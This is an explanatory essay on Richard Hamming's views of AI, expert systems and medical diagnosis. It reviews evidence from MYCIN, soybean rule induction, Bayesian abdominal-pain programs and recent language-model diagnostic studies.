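# Richard Hamming on Expert Systems, Medical Diagnosis and Practical Uses of AI

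## Hamming's course and the question he asked about machines

Richard Hamming (1915–1998) was an American mathematician who invented Hamming codes, which let computers find and correct errors in their own data. Late in his career he taught military officers at the Naval Postgraduate School in Monterey, California, and turned one of his courses into a book, *The Art of Doing Science and Engineering* (1997). Three of its thirty chapters deal with artificial intelligence (AI). They describe what programs were doing by the mid-1990s in medicine, mathematics, music, games, robotics and other fields, and give Hamming's opinion of where machines would do better than people.

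According to Loomis and Potter's (2002) memorial tribute, *Richard W. Hamming*, Hamming came to computers through the atomic bomb project. He joined the Manhattan Project at Los Alamos in April 1945 to keep the IBM relay computers running so that the physicists could go back to theory. A year later he moved to Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, where he stayed for thirty years and developed his error-correcting codes. These codes add a few check digits to a string of ones and zeros, placed so that the pattern of failed checks gives the position of a wrong digit. Since a binary digit has only two possible values, knowing which digit is wrong is enough to correct it. A fifty-digit string uses six check digits, leaving forty-four for the message.

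The Association for Computing Machinery gave him its Turing Award in 1968 for this and for his work on numerical methods and automatic coding systems, according to the citation on the Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming Resources* page. AI was not among the reasons given for the award. Hamming had followed the subject almost from its beginnings, and in the late 1940s he argued with colleagues about what "machine" and "thinking" mean. But he wrote about AI as someone who worked in computing, not as an AI researcher.

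Hamming went to Monterey in 1976 with the aim, in his words, of "teaching future admirals how to think". The course behind the book was officially titled "Future Engineering Practice", but people at the school called it "Hamming on Hamming" because he drew heavily on his own career. *Course Introduction* (Brutzman, 2006) dates its first presentation to the early 1990s. Almost all the students were officers, from every branch of the American forces, and about 15% came from foreign militaries. In the preface, Hamming picks 2020 as a convenient year to prepare them for. He reckoned that technical knowledge doubles about every 17 years, and he repeated a common estimate that half of what an engineer learns in school is obsolete in 15 years. A list of AI programs would therefore have been of little use to these students by the time they held senior posts. He told them that the technical content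 only illustrated the real subject, which was "style of thinking".

The Naval Postgraduate School's *Hamming on Hamming* course list dates the three AI lectures to 7, 11 and 13 April 1995. About thirty students attended that year's course in the room, and between five and forty more followed it over the internet, according to the school's page for *The Art of Doing SCIENCE and Engineering*. Hamming had just covered the history of hardware, software and applications, and he introduced AI as the question of where applications might stop. In chapter 6 he explains why the subject matters, struggles to define thinking, and sets out his doubts about expert systems, which are programs that apply rules obtained from human specialists to reach a specialist's conclusions. Chapter 7 surveys what machines had done, from geometry and music to medical diagnosis, robots and chess. Chapter 8, barely two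 pages long, contains only instructions for two discussions, one on whether machines can think and the other on future uses of computers in the student's own field.

### Which burdens machines can relieve

Hamming writes in chapter 6 that people usually frame the problem of AI by asking which of the things humans do machines can also do. He preferred to ask: "Of all of life's burdens, which are those machines can relieve" or significantly ease? He doesn't argue for the change step by step, but several reasons for it appear in the surrounding pages.

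The usual question, whether machines can think, had not produced a useful answer. A Jesuit-trained engineer at Bell Laboratories had defined thinking as what humans can do and machines cannot, which rules out machine thinking by definition and gives no information about any particular machine. Every night for a year, at bedtime, Hamming asked himself what was the smallest program he would believe could think. He found no answer, decided that it was the wrong question, and concluded that thinking might be a matter of degree. It is usually much easier to find out whether a machine has eased a burden.

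Pride was another reason. Hamming (1995) opened his 7 April lecture, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, by telling the class that the underlying problem in "can machines think?" was their own ego. He said they knew that machines calculated faster and more cheaply, and they disliked feeling inferior to something people had built. A contest between people and machines is bound to provoke that feeling, and more strongly than a search for burdens to hand over to machines.

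The usual question also leaves out jobs that no person does. Hamming's example in chapter 6 is the pacemaker, which keeps people alive without imitating anything a doctor or nurse could do by hand. Another is a vehicle exploring Mars, where a radio signal may take 20 minutes or more to get there and back. Suppose the vehicle has passed between two rocks and turned a little, and the ground starts to fall away under its front wheels. Simply backing up will not save it, and advice from Earth will come too late, so its designers have to build in some "intelligence" beforehand. They can do this without deciding whether the vehicle thinks.

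One difficulty with his question is that people disagree about what counts as a burden. Work that one person would gladly give up may be another's living and source of pride. Hamming recognized this at the end of chapter 7, where he asks where doctors would be left if programs did their job significantly better.

### The price of believing and of disbelieving

Hamming did not want his students to be certain either that computers can think or that they cannot. In chapter 6 he warns that a future leader who is sure they cannot will be slow to use them and will have little part in computerizing his own organization, a change Hamming regarded as inevitable. A leader who is sure they can think is "very apt to fall into a first class failure". Hamming repeats the warning in chapter 7, where he says misplaced faith leads to "a really great fiasco".

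He thought one of the two errors was more common among his students. Most started out against AI, he reports, and class discussions were generally hostile to machines, though a little less so every year. He therefore aimed much of the three chapters at doubters. He advised everyone to put their opinion into words, decide what evidence would show it to be wrong, and argue the opposite side, all the harder if they felt sure. The school's summary slides of the third session, *Artificial Intelligence III* (2003), record one exchange in which a student objected that nobody should want machines to think, because they would then become as unreliable as people. Hamming called it a very good point and asked whether machines might in the long run do what people cannot.

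His distrust of the believers rested largely on the record of the field's leaders. In chapter 1 Hamming cites a saying that short-term predictions are always optimistic and long-term ones always pessimistic, which is usually explained by people's trouble grasping compound growth. Computing fitted this pattern. In the opening lecture of the course, Hamming (1995) recalled that his forecasts of how much computing he would need kept turning out too low, even one he had deliberately set very high. AI was his counterexample, because almost all its leaders had made long-term predictions that failed. He told the students that these were unlikely to come true in their lifetimes, though many would "in the fullness of time". The one forecast he specifies, in chapter 6, is from 1958, when Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of the field, predicted that a program would become world chess champion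 within ten years.

That is weak support for "almost all", since he doesn't count how many predictions came true or failed. His own guess about the students' lifetimes was also a long-term prediction, and he warns in the same chapter that unforeseen inventions can upset the most careful forecast. In chapter 4 he describes neural networks, programs that learn from examples of inputs and acceptable outputs without anyone specifying how to get from one to the other. He calls them "a coming field" and expects them to play a large part in the future of computers, but says that he will have to skip them. He also saw commercial promise in AI, predicting in chapter 5 that it will eventually deliver enough to justify its cost in computing.

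### Ten advantages and the equivalent job

At the end of chapter 1, Hamming lists ten advantages of computers over people, and he returns to the list in chapters 7 and 8. He says computers are cheaper, faster, more precise and more dependable. They can control processes that change too quickly for a person to control, they never get bored, and they take in and send out far more information. They also switch to new work easily, survive in places that would harm a person, and spare managers personnel problems.

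Speed, rapidity of control and bandwidth (the amount of information that can pass in or out each second) are related. Hamming's favourite illustration was the modern military aircraft, which engineers had deliberately made unstable to improve its performance. A computer corrects the aircraft's attitude every millisecond, which the pilot could not do, and the pilot is lost if the computer fails. In the opening lecture Hamming estimated that a person can process 50 or perhaps 60 bits per second, far too little for central control of a complicated, fast-changing situation.

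Accuracy, reliability and freedom from boredom all concern steadiness. Hamming told the class that a bowler who could throw the ball in exactly the same way every time would bowl a perfect game, yet even experts rarely bowl one. He considered the machine's freedom from boredom "an overwhelming advantage". A computer can monitor an atomic pile for an event that has not occurred in four years and respond properly when it does, whereas a human would have stopped paying attention long before.

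Lower costs, easier retraining and fewer personnel problems are the advantages a manager would see in machines. Machines don't draw pensions, join unions or quarrel with each other. Hamming had sat on the board of a computer company that at one point kept more than half the machines it made to mechanize its own production line, because this made production so much cheaper. A person being retrained has to unlearn old habits and then practise new ones, while a computer needs only a new program. Hamming made this sound easier than it was, because somebody has to write the new program, and in chapter 4 he doubts that great programmers can come out of a classroom.

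Hostile environments are a somewhat different case, because the machine's advantage there is simply that it can be present. Hamming's examples include outer space, deep water, high radiation and warfare. He did not know how a crew would survive the radiation on a journey to Mars, and thought people might decide not to send anyone that far.

Hamming left the advantages of people off the list because he expected every student to be making that list already, though in the lecture he did credit humans with flexibility. A more serious gap is that the list doesn't address whether anyone can write the program for a job, which was the hard part for work that depends on judgment. All ten entries describe how well or how cheaply a machine does the job once the program exists.

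Part of Hamming's answer was that mechanization requires an equivalent product rather than an identical one. In chapter 2 he observes that when manufacturers went from making things by hand to making them by machine, they also went from "mainly screws and bolts to rivets and welding". A worker can line up two holes by eye and feel a bolt's thread catch, but a machine that imitated those movements would have been harder to build. Rivets and welds also hold two pieces of metal together, and they suit machines better. Similarly, firms that bought accounting machines had to alter their accounting systems somewhat. Hamming says the designer has to identify "the essentials of the job" and mechanize those, and has to plan from the start for maintenance in the field, which in the long run often costs more than everything else.

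In chapter 5, Hamming extends the idea of an equivalent product to an "equivalent job", using an example from physics. Jack Kane, a scientist at Bell Laboratories, wanted to attach a small computer to the cyclotron at Brookhaven, a huge and expensive particle accelerator that the laboratories used heavily. The computer gathered and reduced the data during a run and displayed them on a small oscilloscope. The experimenters could now see at once that a specimen was off centre, or that something odd was happening at the edge of the spectrum, and could stop and make changes instead of discovering the trouble after the run. The physicists were now doing a different and better experiment rather than an automated version of the old one, and Hamming believed that the cheap computer at least doubled the cyclotron's effective productivity.

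The principle depends on somebody knowing what the essentials are, and a redesign can lose something that mattered. In an example from Hamming's own career, he told the heads of Bell Laboratories in the 1950s that they were doing one experiment in ten on computers and would be doing nine in ten before he left. He was proud of the prediction, but in chapter 2 he admits that simulation draws scientists away from looking at nature, and he expected them to go too far "frequently".

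### People and machines together

When a machine does an equivalent but not identical job, comparing it with the person who did the old job is less useful, and Hamming had little interest in the comparison. In chapter 7, he describes watching Max Mathews and John Pierce at Bell Laboratories program a computer to calculate the height of a sound wave at each instant, then turn the numbers into a voltage and the voltage into sound. Composers had often waited years to hear their work performed. With a computer, they could hear a piece soon after writing it, and so develop a style much faster. "This is the type of AI that I am interested in", he writes, meaning what humans and machines can do together rather than how they compete. The pilot and computer of the unstable aircraft also work together in this way, with the pilot setting the broad strategy and the computer handling the details.

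In the same passage, Hamming expects robots to displace many people from routine work, and he doubts that training will fit all of them for something else. But he thinks much of the talk of conflict between people and machines comes from wounded pride. In chapter 8 he complains that people cling to their supposed superiority instead of looking for places where machines would improve matters. He grants that humans are superior in some areas, but adds that these are "seldom where you first think they are".

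## Expert systems and the rules experts cannot state

Before discussing expert systems in chapter 6, Hamming describes an older goal of writing one program that could solve problems of any kind. Newell and Simon, then at the RAND Corporation, had studied how people solve puzzles such as the missionaries and cannibals, in which three of each must cross a river in a two-seat boat without the cannibals outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. They examined people's reports of their own reasoning and tried to write programs that would reason similarly. They also started the General Problem Solver, which held a few general rules, such as comparing the present situation with the goal and looking for a step that reduces the difference. The user supplied the details of each problem.

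Hamming says the use of general rules "didn't work too well". By his account, researchers began with about 5 rules, proposed 50 a decade later, and 500 a decade after that. By the time of his course, the approach was called rule-based logic, his term for programs that reason by applying many stored "if this, then that" rules. Some had 5,000 rules, and he had heard of 50,000 in some areas.

The thousands of rules in later programs differed in kind from the General Problem Solver's, because they were mostly about particular subjects, such as lungs or computer parts. Edward Feigenbaum, who worked on many of the early expert systems at Stanford, argued that general problem solvers were too weak for demanding work. *The Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Feigenbaum, 1977) attributes a program's performance mainly to its specialist knowledge and only secondarily to its method of reasoning. Human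 expertise is also specialized; a chess master, for example, is unlikely to be an expert in algebra as well.

Hamming described building an expert system as talking with some experts, extracting their rules, and putting the rules into a program, "and then you have an expert!" He had three objections. In many fields, especially medicine, he said, world-famous experts are not much better than beginners. Experts can also report only their conscious reasoning, while their skill seems to rest on patterns formed in the mind over some ten years of intensive work. Finally, nobody knew when the method would work. It had "spectacular successes" in some areas and failures in others that looked similar, and he took this to mean that success depended largely on luck.

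### A soybean diagnosis, step by step

PLANT/ds, a University of Illinois program that diagnoses 17 common soybean diseases, is small enough to follow by hand. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois* (Michalski, Davis and colleagues, 1983) describes how computer scientists and plant pathologists built it. They chose 41 descriptors, such as the month, the rainfall and the condition of the leaves, that a grower could determine without a microscope. The program prompts the user for one descriptor at a time, choosing the one that should narrow the diagnosis most, and compares the plant with the rule for each disease.

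A rule is a list of conditions followed by a diagnosis. Each condition gets a number from 0 to 1, its "evidence degree", according to how well the plant satisfies it. Some conditions can only score 0 or 1, while others can score in between. For bacterial pustule, which is most likely in August, August counts as 1, July and September as 0.8, June as 0.6 and any other month as 0.2. The pathologists also separated significant signs, without which the disease is improbable, from signs that only confirm it. The program averages each group, multiplies the significant average by 0.8 and the confirmatory average by 0.2, and adds the two.

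Suppose it is August, with normal rainfall and temperature. The disease has damaged whole fields. The plants have normal stems, but they have lost leaves early, and the remaining leaves have spots without yellow halos and mildew on their upper surface. The rule for downy mildew fits most of this, except that it requires mildew on the lower surface. It also requires mouldy seeds, but only in September and October, so in August the program treats that condition as satisfied. In the published calculation six of seven significant conditions hold, which gives an average of 0.86. One of the two confirmatory signs is present (early leaf loss) and the other is absent (malformed leaves), for an average of 0.5. The score for downy mildew is therefore

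0.8 × 0.86 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.79.

The printed rule for downy mildew has eight significant conditions, and counting them all would give 0.80, which doesn't change the diagnosis. The rule for powdery mildew has only three: the right month, abnormal leaves, and mildew on the upper surface. The plant meets all three, and it meets one of the two confirmatory conditions, since the temperature is high enough but the rainfall is not below normal. Powdery mildew therefore scores 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90, which makes it the first choice. The program still lists downy mildew as an alternative because its score is within 0.2 of the highest. If the mildew had been on the lower surface, downy mildew would have scored 0.90 and powdery mildew 0.64, just under the 0.65 needed for the program to mention it.

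These scores measure how well a plant matches a description. They don't account for how common each disease is, which a probabilistic diagnosis would start from. Their advantage is that a pathologist can read the rule, see why the program ranked powdery mildew first, and correct a condition or weight that looks wrong.

### Whether experts beat beginners

Two of Hamming's objections are in tension. If experts develop patterns over ten years of work that guide them well, they should be clearly better than beginners. If they are hardly better, the patterns are not worth much, and it matters less that nobody can extract them. Hamming doesn't discuss this. He says that "many different studies" had measured the small gap between experts and beginners, but he names none.

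MYCIN was an expert system, developed at Stanford, that chose antibiotics for serious infections. In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) gave written summaries of ten difficult meningitis cases to the program, five specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow in infectious diseases, a resident (a doctor still in training) and a medical student. Eight specialists from other institutions then rated their prescriptions and the treatment each patient had actually received, 100 prescriptions in all, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer.

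| Prescriber | Prescriptions rated acceptable | Cases in which the treatment missed a treatable organism |
|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 65% | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists | 55.5% on average (42.5% to 62.5%) | 0 or 1 each |
| Infectious disease fellow | 60% | 1 |
| Patients' own physicians | 57.5% | 0 |
| Resident | 45% | 1 |
| Medical student | 30% | 3 |

The specialists did almost twice as well as the student, which counts against Hamming. But the fellow did better than the average specialist, and the resident narrowly beat the weakest one. The comparison included only one student and one resident, both fresh from six weeks of training in infectious diseases, so it can't settle much about beginners in general. MYCIN also only narrowly beat the best specialist, with 52 acceptable ratings out of 80 to the specialist's 50.

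Disagreement among the judges partly explains why nobody scored higher. In two earlier evaluations, whose judges knew they were rating a computer, MYCIN's approval had been about 75%, and its developers had hoped for 90%. After the meningitis study, the project's paper *The Problem of Evaluation* calculated that two of the study's evaluators would disagree about 40% of the time on whether a prescription was acceptable. It also scored the evaluators' own prescriptions against each other. They averaged 70%, and four of the eight evaluators scored higher than MYCIN. So the program did as well as good specialists on these cases, but there were probably still better ones to learn from.

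Hamming's claim holds up better for predictions about people. *The process-performance paradox in expert judgment* (Camerer and Johnson, 1991) reviews research on experts who predict complicated outcomes, such as success in graduate school or a return to crime. According to Hambrick's (1998) summary of the chapter, professionals and graduate students both beat novices at some kinds of clinical assessment, but the professionals were no better than the students. Full-time radiologists were no better than advanced medical students at finding lesions in abnormal lungs. Camerer and Johnson concluded that in some fields training improves prediction but experience adds nothing. Hamming's "beginners" may therefore have had a good deal of training. The lung result does not hold for all of radiology, since experts read CT and MRI scans faster and more accurately than novices.

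Expert judgment seems to depend on whether a field lets people learn from their mistakes. *Cognitive expertise research and knowledge engineering* (Bolger, 1995), published in the year of Hamming's lectures, reviewed the research for people who build expert systems. Bolger reports that weather forecasters and bridge players can judge probabilities very well. They meet the same kind of event repeatedly, find out unmistakably what happened, and have practice in using probabilities. Life insurance underwriters are in a much worse position. Bolger and his colleagues found that underwriters never reviewed claims made more than five years after a policy began, so they could not learn the outcomes of many of their decisions.

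This partly reconciles Hamming's objections. Long practice probably teaches experts patterns in every field, but the patterns will be good only where feedback is good. Chess masters, who by one estimate need about 30,000 hours of practice to reach that level, recognize familiar groups of pieces at a glance. Where feedback is poor, experts can learn false patterns. Camerer and Johnson describe "configural rules", in which the meaning of one fact depends on another, as when an admissions officer considers only applicants who have both good grades and good test scores. Such rules are easy to apply and explain, but experts often base them on a few cases or on correlations that aren't real. A program that copied these rules would copy the mistakes too.

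An alternative to copying the expert is to use a simple weighted sum of the relevant facts. In many of these fields, this formula predicts slightly better than the expert does, even when the weights come from the expert's own past judgments. The formula does better because it applies the weights the same way every time. People do better when a rare fact overrides everything else. For example, someone's habits are a good guide to where they will go on Friday, unless they have just broken a leg. Using the formula is close to what Hamming meant by an equivalent job, because it serves the same purpose as the expert's judgment without imitating the reasoning. He doesn't make this connection in his remarks on expert systems.

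### What experts can report about their own reasoning

Hamming's second objection concerns tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot put into words. If much of an expert's skill is tacit, interviews alone are not enough for knowledge acquisition, the work of putting an expert's knowledge into a form a program can use. Psychologists had been debating for some time how far people can report their own reasoning.

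Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people usually explain a judgment by working out what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they made it. Their explanation is correct only when the real cause happens to be noticeable and plausible. In one experiment they cite, people wrote essays against their own opinion and afterwards moved towards the essay's position. When the experimenters asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and did not realize that it had changed. If experts do the same, a doctor who explains a diagnosis may be reciting the textbook signs that ought to have mattered.

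Simon, who had studied puzzle solvers' reports with Newell, replied with Ericsson in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980). They argued that people can report whatever they are attending to while they work, and that the inaccurate reports came from questions about things the person had never attended to. Someone who thinks aloud during a particular problem gives better evidence than someone who is asked "How did you do these tasks?" after a long series of them. This is a reason to be wary of simply asking an expert for rules. But Ericsson and Simon also accepted that mental processes become automatic with repetition, until few or no intermediate steps are left to report. The two sides are therefore close to agreeing on the point that matters most for Hamming, the practised expert's immediate sense of what kind of case this is.

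Feigenbaum agreed that experts know more than they realize. He thought patient work on many specific cases could bring this knowledge out, and offered PUFF, a program that interprets breathing tests, as an example. Its builders ran cases through the program, showed the results to a lung specialist, and repaired the rules when the specialist saw a gap or a wrong diagnosis. After less than 50 hours with the specialist, they had 55 rules that no textbook contained. On 150 new cases, the program's results agreed with expert interpretations about 90% to 100% of the time, depending on the disease and on how closely the severity had to match. But most of PUFF's evidence was instrument measurements, so the specialist did not have to describe how a patient looked.

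### Stated rules against induced rules

The soybean project was a more direct test. In 1980 Michalski and Chilausky compared two sets of rules for diagnosing the same soybean diseases. They wrote one set from plant pathologists' descriptions of how they made diagnoses. They got the other by rule induction, in which a program derives rules from solved examples, here several hundred plants that pathologists had already diagnosed. Michalski and colleagues report that, on 340 test cases, the program's first choice was correct 71.8% of the time with the experts' stated rules and 97.6% of the time with the induced rules.

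This supports Hamming, though less strongly than it first appears, since the pathologists' decisions evidently contained more than their explanations did. The stated rules did much better when alternative diagnoses counted as well. The right disease was then on the list in 96.9% of cases, against 100% for the induced rules, and the lists were of similar length, averaging nearly three diagnoses per case. The pathologists had mostly named the right signs, but their rules often failed to put the right disease ahead of its closest rivals, which depends on how much each sign should count. That is a smaller failure than Hamming's objection would suggest, although people do find it hard to put such weightings into words.

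There are also doubts about the data. Around 1990, Marion Edwards, a teaching fellow at the University of Buckingham, tried to work with a public copy of the cases and could not reproduce the published results, even for simple rules. According to her notes, which Bloedorn (1992) passed on in *Soybean data explanation*, 144 cases recorded a "normal" stem on a plant that had fallen over, and 39 gave a colour for stem cankers the plant did not have. Somebody had probably reversed a yes and a no in the coding. These contradictions don't overturn the experiment, because the public copy was not identical to the original data and her corrections raised her own average accuracy only from 82.9% to 83.0%.

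Her complaints about the rules are more worrying. The experts' rule for one root rot required less rain than normal, but all ten test cases in the public copy had more than normal. For a leaf disease, the experts' rule and the induced rule required opposite rainfall conditions. If someone recorded a pathologist's condition backwards, part of the gap between 71.8% and 97.6% came from a clerical error rather than tacit knowledge.

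Rule induction still depends on experts. Pathologists had diagnosed the example plants, and people had chosen the descriptors. In *Capturing Expertise by Rule Induction*, Bloomfield asks why experts who cannot state their rules should be any better at picking a complete set of examples or knowing which features to record. Induced rules can also fit every example and still miss the principle behind them. Bloomfield gave a commercial induction program, Expert-Ease, ten points from a graph, each labelled as on or off the line where X equals Y. The program never found the rule "X equals Y". It divided the graph into blocks that happened to sort those ten points correctly, and would label any new point by the block it fell into.

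### Success and failure in industry

Hamming's remark that expert systems had both spectacular successes and plain failures was fair. The best-known success was R1, later called XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to check customers' orders for its VAX computers. For a typical machine of about 90 components, the program worked out what was missing from the order and how everything should fit together. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, report that it grew from about 750 rules in 1980 to about 3,500, which took more than 50 person-years, and that it configured over 97% of VAX-11 orders. Three earlier attempts to automate the job had failed, at least partly because ordinary programming made the knowledge hard to see and change.

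R1 was nearly cancelled three times because the word "expert" had led people at the company to expect a program that made no mistakes. Digital responded by sorting the errors by type and making a particular person responsible for fixing each type. This worked because engineers had designed the computers, so the facts about them were on record, and because people could recognize a wrong configuration when a part was missing or did not fit. There is no such clear test of whether an algebra program has succeeded in "simplifying" an expression.

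The first version of the Dipmeter Advisor, Schlumberger's program for oil exploration, failed because it was too slow, a problem Hamming doesn't mention. It was ready for testing in 1980, but it held up the experts it was supposed to help, and the company had to rebuild it. MYCIN never came into routine clinical use, despite its score against the Stanford specialists. Its developers came to think that the wording of questions, the quality of explanations and even the keyboard could matter as much to doctors as good advice.

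One can explain these outcomes in hindsight, so "luck" is too strong a word, but predicting them was harder. Bobrow and colleagues offered guidelines for choosing suitable tasks, but they drew them from three successful projects, and successes alone can't show which features the failures lacked. In 1995, Hamming could still reasonably complain that nobody firmly understood when the method would work.

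### Experts as graders

The systems that now give medical advice are large neural networks, the kind of program that Hamming had skipped, and they learn from text rather than from interviews with experts. During training, a computer adjusts billions of numerical weights until the network predicts text well, and further training favours answers that people or automatic graders prefer. Nobody has to state a rule for telling one disease from another. Bloomfield's question about who chooses the examples still applies, and finding out why such a network gave a certain answer is much harder than reading the rule for downy mildew.

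Experts' stated criteria are being used again, now to grade AI models' answers. For HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, 262 physicians wrote criteria for judging a model's answers in 5,000 conversations about health. A criterion might add points for telling the user to call an ambulance or subtract points for a wrong dose. A second model checks which criteria each answer meets.

This requires less of the experts than PLANT/ds did, because they only have to describe a good answer, not the reasoning behind it. The physicians who judged MYCIN's prescriptions could also recognize treatment they approved of, though they often disagreed with each other. But written criteria contain only what physicians put into words. A quality they would notice in a colleague but never think to write down earns no points, and a model trained to score well on such criteria could lose that quality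 without scoring lower.

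## Medical diagnosis: accuracy and legal responsibility

Hamming doubted that experts could supply the rules they use, but he still expected machines to become good at diagnosis. He introduces the subject in chapter 7 with medical work that machines were already doing. They had taken over much of the analysis of blood samples from "unreliable humans looking through microscopes", and in many hospitals they monitored emergency patients. The monitoring computers alerted nurses promptly, and Hamming doubted that full-time nurses could do as well without them.

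Hamming thought machines could go further and make the diagnosis. A doctor may never have seen a case of a rare disease, but a program can store all the relevant diseases and doesn't forget them. Given the symptoms, it can name the probable disease or call for further tests. It can also store the probability of each disease and update it quickly during an epidemic. He concluded that in the long run machines could probably do better than the average doctor, or even one somewhat above average. He considered this the right comparison because the best doctors can treat only a tiny part of the population.

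This fits his doubts about expert systems, since neither memory nor probabilities depend on an expert's tacit knowledge. Textbooks describe the rare diseases, and a hospital can count how often each disease occurs and how often it causes each symptom. His view fits less well with his remark in chapter 6 that world-famous experts in medicine are not much better than beginners. If that were true, average doctors would be nearly as good as the best, and patients would lose little by seeing an average one.

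### How an epidemic changes a diagnosis

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a disease once the symptoms are known. It starts from the prior probability, which is how likely the disease is before anyone considers the symptoms. Suppose that 80% of people with a certain disease show a particular pattern of symptoms, that 10% of other patients show it too, and that 1% of a clinic's patients have the disease. Out of 1,000 patients, ten are sick and eight of them show the pattern. So do 99 of the other 990. A patient with the pattern therefore has the disease with probability

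(0.80 × 0.01) / (0.80 × 0.01 + 0.10 × 0.99) = 8/107, or about 7.5%.

Now suppose an epidemic raises the prior probability to 10%. Of 1,000 patients, 80 sick people and 90 others show the pattern, so a patient with the pattern has an 80/170, or about 47%, chance of being sick. A doctor who still judged the same symptoms by last month's patients would put the risk at less than a sixth of its true value.

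A further test works in the same way. If it is positive for 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of those without it, and its errors are unrelated to the symptoms, a positive result raises a 7.5% probability of disease to 39%, and a 47% probability to 88%.

If only one patient in 10,000 has a disease, the same symptoms raise its probability to just 0.08%. A program that remembers such a rare disease should still rank it very low until a more specific sign appears. The program also needs current figures for how common each disease is, and early in an epidemic nobody may have them.

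### Diagnostic programs before 1995

Tim de Dombal, a surgeon in Leeds, had built a program very like the one Hamming describes, though Hamming names none in this passage. It applied Bayes' rule to acute abdominal pain, using frequencies counted in earlier patients to choose between causes such as appendicitis and a perforated ulcer. In *Computer-aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1972), de Dombal and colleagues tested it on 304 patients as they came into hospital. The program was right in 91.8% of cases, compared with 79.6% for the most senior doctor to see each patient. In a companion study that year, the program became less accurate when the team replaced the counted frequencies with clinicians' own estimates, so its advantage evidently came from the counting, which is consistent with Hamming's argument.

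A much larger trial tested whether the program helped doctors. Adams and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, followed 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors at eight centres. After the computers arrived, the accuracy of the doctors' initial diagnoses rose from 45.6% to 65.3%. The share of appendicitis patients whose appendix had perforated fell from 23.7% to 11.5%, and deaths fell by 22%. But the trial compared results before and after the computers arrived, without random assignment. The doctors had also begun to record symptoms on a standard form and to hear how their diagnoses had turned out, and either change could have helped them.

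De Dombal's program dealt with a single complaint, and programs for medicine in general had weaker results. In *Performance of Four Computer-Based Diagnostic Systems* (1994), published a year before Hamming's lectures, Berner and colleagues tested four programs on 105 difficult cases collected from ten specialists. The correct diagnosis appeared somewhere in a program's list in 52% to 71% of cases, depending on the program. On average, the programs suggested fewer than half of the diagnoses that the specialists thought reasonable. But each program also suggested about two diagnoses per case that the specialists had overlooked and then agreed were relevant.

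These extra suggestions support Hamming's expectation that the machine would prompt the doctor. The misses show how much work it takes to load a machine with "all the relevant diseases", as he put it, because only 63 of the 105 cases had a diagnosis that all four programs covered. Berner and colleagues did not give doctors the same test, so their figures don't show whether the programs beat the average doctor.

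People had long been making Hamming's prediction. Moreira (2024), in a review of *Digitizing Diagnosis*, a history of the field, quotes an anonymous referee who wrote in 1966 that only "ignorants, Luddites, and denialists" would deny that computers would soon make better value judgments than the average physician. The projects in that history, including MYCIN, had good scientists and the support of respected institutions but still failed to gain wide use.

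### Simulated patients in 2026

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, MAI-DxO, does most of what Hamming asked for. It has a language model play a panel of doctors. In the version Nori and colleagues described in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), one member keeps a ranked list of diagnoses and revises their probabilities after each finding. Others choose tests, look for evidence against the leading diagnosis, monitor costs and check the panel's work.

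Each test case starts with a few lines about a patient. MAI-DxO or a human doctor then asks questions and orders tests, and a second model with the full case record releases only what they ask for. If the record doesn't include a test they order, this model generates a plausible result.

The latest results appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) reports that the company's system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for generalist physicians who could use reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%. King and Nori's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (2025) reported up to 85% for an earlier version, more than four times the physicians' rate. The physicians in that test could not look anything up, so the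 newer comparison is fairer to physicians.

When the earlier results came out, The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* asked whether the test was about "finding zebras, not recognising horses", a zebra being medical slang for a rare disease. This matters under Bayes' rule because a program loses nothing by suspecting unusual diseases when nearly every patient in the test has one. In an ordinary clinic, the same habit would send many people for unnecessary tests. The emergency cases partly answer this objection, because the system still easily outperformed the doctors on them.

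Generalists are also close to the average doctors Hamming had in mind, so these results support his view. However, EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) points out that the simulation did not establish whether patients would be better off. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that performance depends heavily on the underlying language model and that the system brings only limited gains in emergencies. Microsoft plans to compare the system's recommendations with doctors' decisions at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

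### Doctors with and without the machine

Hamming preferred having people and machines work together to having them compete, but a doctor using a program does not always do better than the program alone. McDuff and colleagues (2025), in *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models*, gave 20 clinicians and a Google model about 300 cases from a medical journal and asked for ten possible diagnoses for each. The clinicians listed the right diagnosis in about a third of cases unaided, 44.4% with internet search and 51.7% with the model. The model alone listed it in 59.1%, so the clinicians using it evidently rejected some of its correct suggestions.

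Goh and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, randomly assigned 92 physicians to make decisions about treatment with or without GPT-4. Those who had it scored 6.5 percentage points higher and took about two minutes longer per case, but they did only about as well as GPT-4 alone.

The best evidence from real patients comes from *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025), a study of 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. A model checked the clinicians' notes in the background and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent physicians judged that clinicians who had the model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those who didn't. Patients in the two groups did not differ significantly in how they said they felt afterwards.

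A doctor's supervision is also less of a safeguard than it may seem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues planted errors in half of the AI advice given to one group of doctors. That group scored about 14 points lower than doctors who received error-free advice, although both groups had been trained to use AI critically.

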